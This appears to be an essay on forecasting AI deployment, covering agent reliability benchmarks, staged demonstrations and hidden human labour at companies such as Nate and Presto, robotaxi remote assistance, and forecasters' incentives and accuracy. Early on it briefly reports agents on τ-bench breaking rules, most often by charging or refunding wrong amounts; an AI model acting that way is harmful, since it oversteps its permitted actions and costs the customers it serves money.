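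An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks each time. One measure of outcome consistency captures this by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaging the results over all tasks. An agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks and always succeeds at the rest scores 1. An agent that has a 10% chance of failing any task scores 0.64, even though both succeed 90% of the time. The first agent is easier to use because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

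Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

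Newer models are better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some recent models are worse at it. If an agent could do this well, people could check only the tasks it reported low confidence on, and k would fall sharply.

The overall score somewhat understates progress because two-ninths of it measures whether the agent took the same steps and used the same resources each time. That matters for audits and budgets, but not for whether the answer is right. Outcome consistency was still low when considered separately. Stronger models have appeared since the study, so its results may be out of date.

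Both benchmarks also have too few tasks to show that an agent is ready to work unchecked. By the RAND report's formula, a perfect score on 26 tasks shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 89%. A perfect score on 165 tasks shows only that it is above 98.2%. Repeating the same tasks adds little evidence, because the attempts are not independent.

### How companies limit their agents

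Companies that use agents have mostly kept people checking them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Most of its results come from the 86 survey responses about systems already in use or being tested with users.

Sixty-eight percent of these systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If errors are independent, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes ten steps 90% of the time. Frequent checks also reduce how much work a single mistake can waste. About 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate them, and respondents said reliability was their biggest difficulty in development.

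Just over half of the teams' systems served their own companies' employees. Interviewees said they started there because mistakes did less damage and staff were on hand to catch them. Agents for outside customers usually helped an expert, who checked the final output. One agent prepared requests for insurers to approve treatment, a job clinicians would otherwise have done themselves.

Teams interviewed said that running the models cost very little compared with expert labour. With this running cost, m, close to zero, the threshold for checked use is roughly k/h, the cost of checking as a share of the cost of doing the work. A company can then make an agent profitable by making its output easier to check, even if the agent gets no better. Newer models didn't always help, and at least one team kept old models running because an upgrade could break a system built around them.

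Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and studied agents that had reached users, so their results are weak evidence about projects that companies abandoned. They also finished collecting data just as better coding agents were coming out. Agents in a new survey would probably run for much longer between checks. The survey would also need to cover who reviews the finished work, because an agent can run for thousands of steps and still hand its result to a person at the end.

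## Staged demonstrations and hidden human labour

Companies that use agents mostly keep people checking them, but outsiders often can't see those people. A forecaster who watches a car, a robot or an app succeed may credit the machine with work a person did, and so base the forecast on a capability the machine doesn't have. The outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey had the opposite effect.

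A false starting point also distorts the apparent pace of progress. In February 2020 the founder of Nate, an American shopping app, told an investor that its automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. Suppose the investor took 95% as the true rate and thought the app needed to reach 99.9%. In Karpathy's terms, 95% is 1.3 nines and 99.9% is three. Nate was about two years old, so it seemed to be adding 0.65 nines a year and to need another

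(3 − 1.3) ÷ 0.65 = 2.6 years.

According to federal prosecutors, the true rate was effectively zero. If so, the app had gained no nines of reliability in two years, and the investor had no progress from which to forecast any date.

There are four kinds of case, which differ in what people do out of sight:

- They edit or rehearse a showing.
- They steer the machine by remote control.
- They do the work that a company sells as automated.
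- They help a machine that does most of the work itself, and the company says so. This is disclosed human fallback.

| Case | What the company showed or said | Share of the work done by people | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla video, 2016 | A car driving itself through a town | Unknown; drivers took over during test runs | An engineer's testimony in 2022 | Tesla's first taxi rides without a monitor in January 2026 |
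| Google Gemini video, 2023 | A spoken conversation about live video | People picked still images and typed the prompts | Google's own explanations, within days | Similar products on sale about a year later |
| Tesla Optimus event, 2024 | Humanoid robots serving drinks and chatting | Unknown | Guests and analysts, within days | Tesla still installing production lines in April 2026 |
| Nate, 2019–2022 | 93% to 97% automated | Virtually all of it until autumn 2021, according to the charges | A news report in June 2022 | Closure in January 2023, charges in April 2025 |
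| Presto Voice, 2022–2023 | Over 95% of orders without intervention | All orders in the first version, about 70% in the next | Presto's own filings, once it was under investigation | A regulator's order in January 2025 |
| Cruise, 2023 | Driverless taxis with remote help | 2% to 4% of driving time, by its own account | A newspaper report and Cruise's reply | Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024 |
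| Waymo, 2026 | Driverless taxis with remote help | At most about two minutes of an agent's time per trip | A Senate hearing and letters | A service that is still growing |

### Edited and rehearsed videos

Tesla's nearly four-minute video of October 2016 shows a Model X driving through side streets, along a highway and into a parking lot while the man in the driver's seat keeps his hands off the wheel. According to This Is Tucson, the opening caption says he "is only there for legal reasons", and Musk promised "no human input at all" in a post.

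In July 2022 testimony for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made its video promoting self-driving. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that the system could not stop at a red light or pull away at a green one, though the car appeared to do both in the video. Elluswamy also testified that Tesla had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that one test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself.

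Tesla defends the video as a forecast. According to *Tesla’s 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company’s engineer testifies*, Elluswamy said its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". Musk had reportedly told staff that he would present it that way, but The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* points out that the caption is in the present tense. Viewers could not have known it was a forecast. The forecast was also far too early, since Tesla's first taxi rides without a monitor came nine years and three months later.

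A company can hide almost any failure rate by filming a demonstration repeatedly until it succeeds. If a self-driving car has probability p of completing a route perfectly, a film crew needs 1/p attempts on average to record a perfect drive. A car that fails nine times in ten needs about ten attempts. The resulting film looks the same as one of a car that never fails, so it shows only that the car can complete the route.

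In Google's December 2023 video introducing its new AI model, Gemini, a person draws, plays games and makes hand gestures while a voice comments as if it were watching live. In the caption, Google said only that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. But the company told Bloomberg that it had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts, some of which it published on its developer blog. In the video, Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures. The published prompt contained three pictures of hands and a hint that this was a game.

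The model could identify the game, so the video exaggerated its speed and ease of use more than its basic ability. Real products soon caught up with the video. OpenAI introduced live video conversations for paying ChatGPT users in December 2024, and Google did the same for some Gemini users the following spring.

Someone who took either video at face value would have believed the capability existed about a year too early in one case and more than nine years too early in the other. Evidence of staging is a reason to lower an estimate of present capability, but it is little help in predicting how long a working product will take. That depends more on how reliable the product has to be.

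### Robots under remote control

On 10 October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots walked among guests at a film studio near Los Angeles, poured drinks and chatted. Musk told the audience that the robot would eventually cost between $20,000 and $30,000 and do almost anything its owner wanted.

Within days of the event, the investment bank Morgan Stanley told clients it understood that Tesla's robots had relied on remote operators. One guest reported hearing from an engineer that AI controlled the walking. Guests' videos suggest that Tesla wasn't trying very hard to hide the operators. In one, a robot's voice tells a guest that a human is assisting it. Tesla has not published a breakdown of what the operators did, so the share of the work done by humans is unknown.

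An operator can't make a robot exceed its physical limits, so a remotely controlled demonstration is good evidence about the robot's motors, balance and hands, but not about the software that would have to replace the operator. That software is probably the harder part of a household robot, so a forecaster who saw the event could easily have thought Tesla was much closer to a product than it was.

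Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, argues that a robot's appearance shapes what people expect it to do. They expect a machine shaped like a person to have a person's abilities, even if its maker claims nothing. Brooks also objects that the "homes" in many humanoid demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around.

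Brooks suggests a correction based on his rule of thumb that a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each further nine. Applied to Tesla's 2016 video, the rule gives late 2026 at the earliest, which is close to what happened. The match is partly luck, because a rehearsed drive isn't a proper laboratory demonstration and nobody has shown that Tesla's taxis have reached 99.9% on any particular measure. The rule is also much more pessimistic than Karpathy's account of adding two or three nines in five years. Brooks drew the rule from his own career in robotics, and it would have been badly wrong if applied to Gemini.

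### Nate and Presto

The shopping app Nate promised that users could buy from any online shop with one tap, and that AI would fill in the sizes, addresses and payment details. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued its founder, Albert Saniger, in April 2025. SEC (2025) alleges that contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, placed virtually all of the orders by hand while he was claiming a success rate of 93% to 97%. In June 2021, as a $34 million funding round was closing, an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

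Criminal charges followed the same week. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate used hundreds of contractors and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the true automation rate. The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025) quotes the indictment's allegation that automation "was always the goal" but "never the reality".

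One investor tried the app, as a careful forecaster should, and the purchase went through. But according to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so they could complete investors' orders quickly. A better test would have been to buy something under an unfamiliar name and time the purchase. Saniger had told another investor that orders took ten seconds on average, and a person filling in the forms would have taken much longer.

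Nate's reliance on human labour became obvious when that labour was interrupted. PhilSTAR Life reports that a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 left a backlog of purchases, and that Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania. That autumn, after more than two years of selling the app as automated, Nate also began to use bots, simple programs that worked only on websites they had been trained for. It closed in January 2023 after a news report cast doubt on its AI and a further funding round failed.

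Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software converted the confirmation back into speech. Workers entered every order in the version that Presto introduced in September 2022, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version on trial from June 2023.

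Presto meanwhile told investors that the system eliminated human order taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. The rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker abroad typed in full still counted as non-intervention. Executives knew this could mislead people. One warned in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

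The narrow definition made some sense for a restaurant owner, because an order that someone abroad handles still frees the staff on site. A forecast of how many restaurants would install the system might therefore have been accurate, but one of how many order-taking jobs AI would eliminate would have been far too high, because the work had mostly moved overseas.

In August 2023, Presto was still claiming that its system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*. In filings that November and December, Presto admitted that people helped with over 70% of orders in the advanced version and with all of them in the original, which most of its restaurants still used. Even by Presto's own definition of orders taken without intervention, the average rate at restaurants using its technology was 85%.

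### Disputed cases

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take goods and leave without stopping at a till. In April 2024 the news site The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India worked on it and that in 2022 they had reviewed 700 of every 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 50. Amazon said this was inaccurate and that its reviewers mostly labelled video to train the system, checking only a small minority of shopping visits, when the software couldn't determine what someone had taken.

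The popular story that people in India watched shoppers live and rang up their purchases goes beyond what The Information reported. The two accounts may also describe different things, since one gives a rate for 2022 and the other is about the system in 2024. Amazon could have resolved the question by publishing the share of visits that people checked each year. Its decision that month to remove the system from its own large American supermarkets doesn't resolve it, because a system can be too expensive for a supermarket for many reasons, and Amazon kept selling it to other shops.

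Builder.ai, a London company that sold app development, went into insolvency in May 2025. A claim then spread online that its AI assistant, Natasha, was really 700 engineers in India. Former employees disputed this in interviews with the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. They said the company employed hundreds of developers to write customers' apps, which was the service it sold, and a much smaller team to build AI tools based on other companies' models.

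Even so, the Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that the company overstated how much of the work AI did, and the company cut its reported 2024 revenue from about $220 million to about $55 million before it collapsed. The restatement matters more to a forecaster than the story about Natasha, because anyone who used the original figure to estimate demand for AI-built apps would have started with a number about four times too high.

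### Enforcement against false claims

American lawyers use the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about AI. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) describes policing it as a top priority of Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025. The Presto order came out that month, and the Nate charges followed three months later under a new administration. The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing Related Securities Fraud* (2025) calls the allegations against Saniger a classic case of AI washing.

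Penalties have varied. The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, after considering its finances and cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. Quinn Emanuel reports that the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company accused of inventing results for its fraud-detection software, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Some AI cases have little to do with what the technology could do. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), prosecutors accused two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI for education, of misleading investors about the company's financial condition.

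These cases come too late to be much use to forecasters. Saniger was charged more than five years after his claim to the investor, and almost three years after the news report that ruined Nate. An investigation can prompt corrections before its final order, though. Presto began correcting its filings once it learned of the SEC's inquiry, over a year before the order. The cases also concern what companies told investors, so they offer little protection against a misleading film made for the public.

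### What a remote assistant does

Robotaxi companies openly say that people help their cars. The best descriptions are in the letters that seven companies sent to Senator Markey in early 2026, the first of which is Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. In Waymo's letter, a request for help goes through these steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question, sometimes even though it could safely carry on alone.
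2. Software passes the question to a free agent with the right training for it. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, and others concern a path around an obstacle.
3. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.
4. If the agent does answer, typically within seconds, the car decides whether to follow the advice.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next question, which may come from any car.

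Waymo's remote agents can't steer its cars. A specialist team in the United States handles crashes and contact with the police, and has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla lets its staff do more. They can change a car's path or move it a short distance, and as a last resort they can drive it at low speed.

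The number of staff limits how much help Waymo's cars can be getting. With about 70 agents on duty around the clock and 400,000 trips a week in February 2026, the most time they could have spent on each trip was

70 × 168 × 60 ÷ 400,000 = 1.8 minutes.

Waymo's cars drove about 10 miles for every trip, including miles without a passenger. A human driver averaging 20 miles per hour would need half an hour to cover that distance. Remote agents were therefore on duty for about 6% of that time, and they spent part of it waiting. Waymo clearly doesn't have people secretly driving its taxis, though the estimate leaves out the people who clean, charge and retrieve them.

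Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, used more help in 2023. The New York Times reported that November, soon after California had suspended Cruise's permits, that its staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that it employed about 1.5 operations workers for each car. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, replied that cars received remote help for 2% to 4% of their driving time, that many requests resolved themselves before anyone looked, and that reducing the figure further would save little money. Cruise also said it had one remote agent for every 15 to 20 cars. The figures are consistent with one another, since such an agent would be busy between

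15 × 2% = 30% and 20 × 4% = 80%

of the time. The figure of 1.5 workers per car included many people who were not remote agents, so it doesn't mean that each taxi had a hidden driver.

Cruise's 2023 figures were more informative about how often remote staff help the cars than anything the companies told Senator Markey in 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo disclosed the size of its remote staff and that about half of them work in the Philippines, which its safety chief had revealed at a Senate hearing. Waymo did not say how often they help, arguing that a raw count of requests is not "material" because cars send requests even when they don't need help. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked how often a human answer changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that too, as a trade secret.

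Brooks objects that Waymo's cars depend on several crews of people, unlike his own company's warehouse robots, which run without remote staff. He makes the same point about food delivery robots, which need at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out and one to take over remotely when something goes wrong. But a human courier would also need someone to hand over the food and a customer to receive it, so only the remote operator does work that automation was supposed to remove.

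The companies answer that their vehicles remain safe without help. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says that if a truck's request for help went unanswered, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. All seven companies also say that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that casts doubt on this claim. In that case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

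The cars depend on people, as Brooks says, though the companies are right that those people don't drive them. A truck that pulls over whenever nobody answers its request for help may be safe, but it can't make deliveries while it is stopped. A deployment forecast should focus on whether the amount of human help is falling.

### Human fallback as a stage towards automation

Human fallback can be a sensible way to introduce a machine, because it lets a company start before the machine can handle every case, and the people who step in produce examples of what the machine should have done. Motional, another robotaxi developer, says in its letter that it can turn plans reviewed by its staff into training data. Presto may have used human fallback this way too. Verdict Foodservice describes a later version of Presto's system that runs without remote workers and passes orders it can't handle to restaurant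 staff.

The same argument is available to a company whose machine is making no progress, and Saniger could have used it. Outsiders can tell the two situations apart by measuring

human minutes per task = interventions per task × minutes per intervention

at several dates. If the product is becoming more automated, this falls as the business grows. If people are simply doing the work, it stays about the same, and the company has to hire in proportion to its customers. Presto's interventions fell from 1 per order to about 0.7 between its two versions, which is some progress but a long way from the 0.05 that investors could have inferred from its claims.

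Percentages are of little use without totals. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and cause about 6% now. Suppose there were 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them caused by such obstacles. If the number with other causes is still 10, the total is now 10 ÷ 0.94, or about 11, a fall of 89%. If the number caused by obstacles is still 90, the total is now 90 ÷ 0.06, or 1,500, which is 15 times as many. The first case is much more plausible, but both are consistent with the reported percentages.

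Waymo says its requests for help per mile have fallen materially, but gives no numbers. California's rate of assisted stops did not fall in mid-2026, but this doesn't disprove Waymo's claim, since two quarters are too few to establish a trend. That rate, 4.9 per 1,000 miles, also can't be compared with Cruise's in 2023, which works out at 200 to 400, because California counts only stops at which someone helped, while Cruise's figure may include requests that the car resolved alone.

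A simple count of staff would be harder to misread. Waymo had 70 agents on duty in February 2026, when it was providing about 400,000 trips a week. By November it was providing about 500,000. If it still had 70 agents on duty then, each trip would take a fifth less agent time, but if it needed 88, the time per trip would not have improved.

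## Who makes the forecasts and what they stand to gain

The founder of Nate and the executives of Presto knew how much of the work people were doing, but the investors they were raising money from did not. Incentives probably also explain part of why companies' public dates have so often been too early. They explain much less about the forecasts that were too low, which came both from an AI company with every reason to sound optimistic and from trained forecasters with nothing to sell.

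### Why companies announce early dates

A company that sells AI can gain from an early date in several ways. The most direct is through its share price, because investors pay today for revenue they expect later. Suppose a product will be worth $100 billion when it arrives, and investors want a return of 20% a year. If they think it is eight years away, it is worth

100 ÷ 1.2⁸ = $23 billion

to them now. If they think it is two years away, it is worth 100 ÷ 1.2² = $69 billion, three times as much, although nothing about the product has changed.

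An early date also helps with recruitment, since engineers who take part of their pay in shares would rather join a project that is about to succeed. It may persuade a rival that it is too late to enter the market, though it could just as easily make the rival hurry.

The argument that optimistic dates bring in money is stronger than the direct evidence for it. The economists Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith collected examples in a 2021 article for Slate. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said his group would simulate a human brain on a supercomputer within a decade. The European Union later promised $1.3 billion for his project, which Funk and Smith say "crashed" in 2015. Uber said for years that self-driving cars were the key to its future profits, then sold its self-driving unit in late 2020. In both cases the forecast helped to justify the spending, but neither case shows that a more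 cautious date would have raised less.

Companies are more cautious when they offer shares to the public, because misleading claims can land them in court. Anthropic's share-offering documents of November 2026 contain no revenue forecast, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). In them, the company warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. Its chief executive was much less guarded in 2025, when he predicted, outside any such document, that AI would soon write nearly all code.

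A forecast also becomes expensive once the company has to act on it, and this turned out to matter a great deal for Anthropic.

### Anthropic's target for 2026

In October 2025, two people familiar with Anthropic's plans described its revenue targets to Reuters. *Exclusive-Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025) gives a goal of $9 billion in run-rate revenue for the end of 2025, which the company roughly met. For 2026, the base case was $20 billion and the best case $26 billion. Reuters called the 2026 targets "even more aggressive", and Anthropic declined to comment on them.

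By 31 October 2026 the run rate was about $81 billion. With two months of the year left, the ratio of outcome to forecast was already

81 ÷ 20 = 4.1

for the base case and 81 ÷ 26 = 3.1 for the best case. The choice of measure doesn't rescue the target, since Anthropic's reported revenue for July to September was $17.0 billion, and four such quarters would make $68 billion, still 2.6 times the best case.

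Companies don't always inflate their forecasts to attract investors. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion and would soon want more, yet this target was not too high.

In a February 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a reason for caution about spending (summarised in Ma (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). An AI company has to reserve computing capacity one to two years before using it. Amodei said that if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would soon pass $1 trillion, and Anthropic could in theory commit about that much to data centres. But if revenue then came in at $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could arrive within one or two years, but he was less sure how soon trillions in revenue would follow, and said it might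 take one, two or even five years more.

A standard result from the theory of stock control shows how far this kind of caution can lower a plan. If each unit of unused capacity costs o and each unit of unmet demand costs u, the cheapest plan is to buy the amount that demand has a probability of

u ÷ (u + o)

of falling below. If unused capacity is four times as costly as unmet demand, that probability is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The company should therefore plan for a level of demand that it thinks it has an 80% chance of exceeding. Anyone who mistakes such a plan for the company's best guess will conclude that it expects much less growth than it really does.

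It isn't clear that Anthropic's target was a plan of this kind. Amodei later gave a different account of the company's expectations, telling developers in May that it had planned for tenfold growth and got 80-fold in the first quarter, on an annualised basis (Fortune, 2026). (Revenue that triples every three months grows 81-fold in a year.) Tenfold growth from $9 billion would be $90 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks about right. Perhaps Anthropic raised its plans after October 2025, or gave investors a lower figure than it used internally. But it ran short of computing capacity in the spring and had to rent some from Musk, which suggests that it hadn't bought enough for anything like the growth it got.

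The low target could also have been an ordinary mistake. Epoch AI's trend line for Anthropic was too low as well, and so was the industry's forecast for OpenAI, so Anthropic could have made the same error as nearly everyone else without a special motive. Its low target does rule out the simplest incentive explanation, that companies exaggerate everything. The facts would fit a version in which companies are bold when a claim commits them to nothing and more careful when they must spend money, but this needs testing on companies other than Anthropic, whose case suggested it.

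### Forrester's $1.2 trillion

Market research firms and consultancies sell both technology forecasts and advice about technology. Mind Matters (2024) argues that this gives them a reason to forecast high. After large consultancies predicted that AI would add about $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, many governments and companies paid the same consultancies for reports on their own prospects.

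The most striking failed forecast in Funk and Smith's article came from the research firm Forrester. They write that Forrester in 2016 predicted "$1.2 trillion in 2020", but in 2020 reported an AI market of only $17 billion. That would be about 1.4% of the forecast.

Forrester's *Insights-Driven Businesses Will Take $1.2 Trillion A Year By 2020* forecast that the combined revenue of 40 public companies and a large group of start-ups would grow from $333 billion in 2015 to $1.2 trillion in 2020. Forrester considered these companies unusually good at using data. Its *You're Not An Insights-Driven Business* names Amazon, Google, Facebook, Uber and Netflix among them, along with Alaska Airlines and The Washington Post. Their revenue included plane tickets and newspaper subscriptions, and the forecast was not an estimate of spending on AI.

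The $1.2 trillion figure seems to have become a market forecast in stages. In its predictions for 2017, Forrester said that investment in AI would triple and that these companies would "steal" $1.2 trillion a year from their competitors, as CIO New Zealand reported. The figure then appears in Emerj's list of market forecasts as the projected value of "cognitive computing technologies".

To score the original forecast, someone would have to add up the 2020 revenue of every company on Forrester's list. Forrester remained confident in the measure. Its *How To Become An Insights-Driven Business* projected $1.8 trillion for just the top 30 companies in 2021, though that is also a forecast.

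If anything, Forrester's forecasts of the AI market look too low. In December 2020 it expected AI software sales to reach $37 billion by 2025, while investors expected $150 billion to $200 billion, according to Forrester's *Artificial Intelligence Software Growth Will Fall Below Current Investor Projections* (2020). Forrester's *Sizing The AI Software Market* gives two reasons for the low figure. Software companies were adding AI features without charging for them, and Forrester expected revenue growth to flatten in 2024 as AI became an ordinary part of every product. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ended 2025 with combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion, which leaves little of the $37 billion for all other sellers of AI software.

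By October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Forrester (2022) had raised its figure for 2025 to $64 billion. The new series started at $33 billion for 2021, nearly twice the $17 billion reported for 2020, so part of the increase probably came from a broader definition.

A forecast can depend more on how the forecaster defines the market than on how optimistic the forecaster is. IDC, a competitor of Forrester, put the AI market in 2021 at $327.5 billion, according to ArnoldIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That is ten times Forrester's figure for the same year. IDC included hardware and services, but these explain little of the gap, since software made up 88% of its total in 2020. Most of the difference must come from what each firm counted as AI software. Comparing one firm's forecast with the other's estimate of the actual market could therefore show a tenfold error in either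 direction.

Analysts can also gain from low forecasts. In October 2025, Forrester (2025) predicted that companies would postpone a quarter of their planned 2026 spending on AI to 2027. A firm that sells advice can profit by telling clients that they are falling behind or that they are wasting money, so its commercial motive is a poor guide to whether its forecasts will be too high or too low.

### What researchers predicted and why

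AI researchers have a partly deserved reputation for promising too much. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

In a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of early AI predictions. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was. For instance, Funk and Smith quote Marvin Minsky as saying in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The quotation comes from a Life magazine article, and Minsky denied having said it. Another researcher interviewed for the article said that many of its quotations were imaginary or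 out of context.

Funk and Smith also quote Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work" that a person can do. Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. His forecast of deployment was therefore much milder than his claim about capability, which was far too optimistic. Critics who quote only the first half obscure this difference.

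A survey gives a fairer picture than famous quotations. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's forecast expired in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT was impressive but did not match an adult's general intelligence. More than half of the respondents were therefore too optimistic, though a large minority were not.

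Muehlhauser also warned that a widely used collection of individual forecasts came mostly from a few small circles. About 70% of them came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or from people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People in the same circle influence one another, so their forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

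Why would researchers be too optimistic if they weren't simply promoting themselves? Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor accept in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* that every field has self-serving reasons for hype, but they think many researchers sincerely believe their forecasts. They offer several causes:

- Researchers had repeatedly solved new problems by collecting more examples and training the same kind of system, so they underestimated how much problems differ.
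- They had spent decades hearing that neural networks would never work. Having proved the sceptics wrong, they tended to dismiss new objections as ignorance.
- They undervalued the knowledge of people in the jobs they hoped to automate, and so counted only the visible part of the work.
- Many had worked on advertising and online recommendations, where a mistake costs almost nothing, so they thought a problem was solved once the test scores were good.

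The last cause fits the record on self-driving cars well, because cars needed several more nines of reliability after the first successful drives. Narayanan and Kapoor give no measurements, though, and their account doesn't easily explain ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff belonged to the community Narayanan and Kapoor describe, yet badly underestimated demand for their own product. People who overestimate what a system can do won't necessarily overestimate how many people will want it.

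### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on forecasters with no product to sell comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions) and 89 were experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

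By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of these asked about AI's performance on particular tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
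| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models led to all four outcomes, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

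Although the experts did better on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and the experts did worse on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and again the experts were further off. In these cases, the experts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate because they expected more change than the superforecasters did.

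The superforecasters' caution may come from relying on base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases. Starting from a base rate usually improves a forecast, but it makes the forecast too low when growth speeds up. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year, rising from 1 to 16 in four years. It has risen by an average of 3.75 a year, so a forecaster who adds that average will predict 19.75 for next year. If the doubling continues, the quantity will reach 32, about 1.6 times the forecast.

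The choice of comparison can distort a forecast just as much. Companies with $9 billion in revenue almost never grow ninefold in a year, so the base rate for large companies would have ruled out Anthropic's growth in 2026. Anthropic's own recent growth would have been a better guide.

Still, a forecaster who had ignored base rates would have done badly in the tournament. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

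All four AI questions were about capability, so the tournament can't show that superforecasters underestimate deployment. Winning a gold medal at a mathematics competition doesn't show how many firms will buy a system. The climate questions were closer to deployment because they covered the price of a product and the output of machines in use, and on those the superforecasters expected too much progress. The AI Digest survey included commercial revenue, and its respondents' forecasts were too low, but they were mostly AI enthusiasts rather than trained forecasters.

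### Telling a motive from an honest mistake

People also announce dates that are too early without meaning to mislead anyone. One cause is what psychologists call the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. They imagine each step going well and leave out the delays they can't foresee. A chief executive who makes this error can announce the same early date as one who exaggerates to raise money.

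Both explanations predict that insiders will be more optimistic than outsiders, so finding this difference would not distinguish between them, though other evidence could.

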